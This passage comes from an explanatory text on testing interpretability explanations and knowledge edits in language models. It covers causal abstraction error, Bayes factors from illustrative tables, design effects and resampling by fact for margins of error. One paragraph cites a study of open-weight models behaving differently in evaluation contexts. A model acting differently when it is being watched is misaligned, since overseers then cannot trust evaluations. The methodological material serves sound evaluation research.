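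A hidden backup path is more serious. Here the explanation treats two variables, $a$ and $b$, as irrelevant, but the system also outputs 1 whenever they differ. In normal operation they never do. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure, causal abstraction error, that sets variables to chosen values and also disturbs the ones that the explanation ignores. It detected all six failures. Without the disturbances, it missed the backup path and one other. (It is odd that IIA missed a failure in which the explanation denies that an intermediate variable affects the output. Copying that variable should change the system's output and not the predicted one, so the result may depend on how the benchmark implements IIA.)

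A test of an edit should therefore vary the parts of the state that are irrelevant according to the explanation and check that the result holds. Values copied from other inputs are safer for this than random noise. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't stop someone from contriving an alignment map that passes. They designed both the measure and the six failures, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

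Thirty interventions exposed most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more to find. In a small transformer compiled to sort numbers, an error that affected a fraction $p$ of inputs took about $2.5/p$ random interventions to detect reliably, whatever the size of the network, so an error on one input in a hundred would take about 250. Choosing inputs on which the accounts disagree requires far fewer interventions.

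### What one success is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a single result. The odds that the edit changed the concept, as against a cue, are multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{result if the concept changed})}{P(\text{result if only a cue changed})}$$

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Test | Concept predicts success | Cue predicts success | A success multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
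|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentence | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| New consequence | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| Consequence the editor also wrote in | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Consequence the model can rarely work out | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 |

If the probability that the concept changed starts at 50 per cent, one success on a new sentence raises it to 51 per cent, whereas one success on a new consequence would raise it to 89 per cent. Reaching 89 per cent with new sentences alone would take 39 independent successes and no failures.

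The last two rows show that leakage makes a success weaker evidence, and that a failure is weaker evidence when the model is weak. The figure for the concept account should therefore be based on how well the unedited model performs on comparable facts.

Evidence from new sentences is also sensitive to small errors in the predicted success rate. If the cue account really predicts 95 per cent success instead of 90, successes provide no evidence against it, however many there are. A similar error for the new consequence, 15 per cent instead of 10, only reduces the factor from 8 to 5.3.

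### A hundred paraphrases of one fact

A hundred paraphrases share one name, one edit and whatever the model had already learned about that person. If they all succeed or fail together, a hundred successes multiply the odds by only 1.056, the same as one success. If they were independent tests, a hundred successes would multiply the odds by $1.056^{100}$, or more than 200.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If each fact has $n$ paraphrases and results within a fact have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent tests by the factor

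$$1+\rho(n-1)$$

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Miller gives a comparable real case, MGSM, a test with 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, and grouping them by question gave 1.62. This implies a correlation of about 0.28. If paraphrases of a fact were equally correlated, a hundred of them would be worth between three and four independent tests. It also means that 2,000 questions about 200 facts would be worth about eight times as much as 2,000 questions about 20.

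To get an honest margin of error, the researcher can resample whole facts:

1. From a test of, say, 20 facts, draw 20 at random with replacement, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the paraphrases of each fact drawn, and treat a fact drawn twice as two facts.
3. Calculate the success rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the rates.

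Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 20 facts has 100 paraphrases, and that 16 facts pass on every paraphrase and 4 fail on every one. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a success rate of 80 per cent with a range of about 78 to 82. Resampling by fact widens the range to about 60 to 95. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of resampling. The correction is sometimes smaller. When *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, resampled 200 groups of related comparisons, the intervals grew by 11 to 27 per cent and the ranking of models stayed the same.

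With few facts, even the corrected range can mislead. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that standard errors grouped in this way need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate have a rate of 8 to 12 per cent. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had 20 items with 84 responses each, and one of its $p$-values rose from 0.025 to 0.18 under resampling. The paper attributes this to a few resamples in which harmful answers were very rare. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that estimates the variation between groups directly.

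The range from resampling by fact applies only to the kinds of fact in the test. If all 20 edits change someone's mother tongue, the range applies only to other mother-tongue edits, and supporting a claim about editing facts in general requires testing other relations too.
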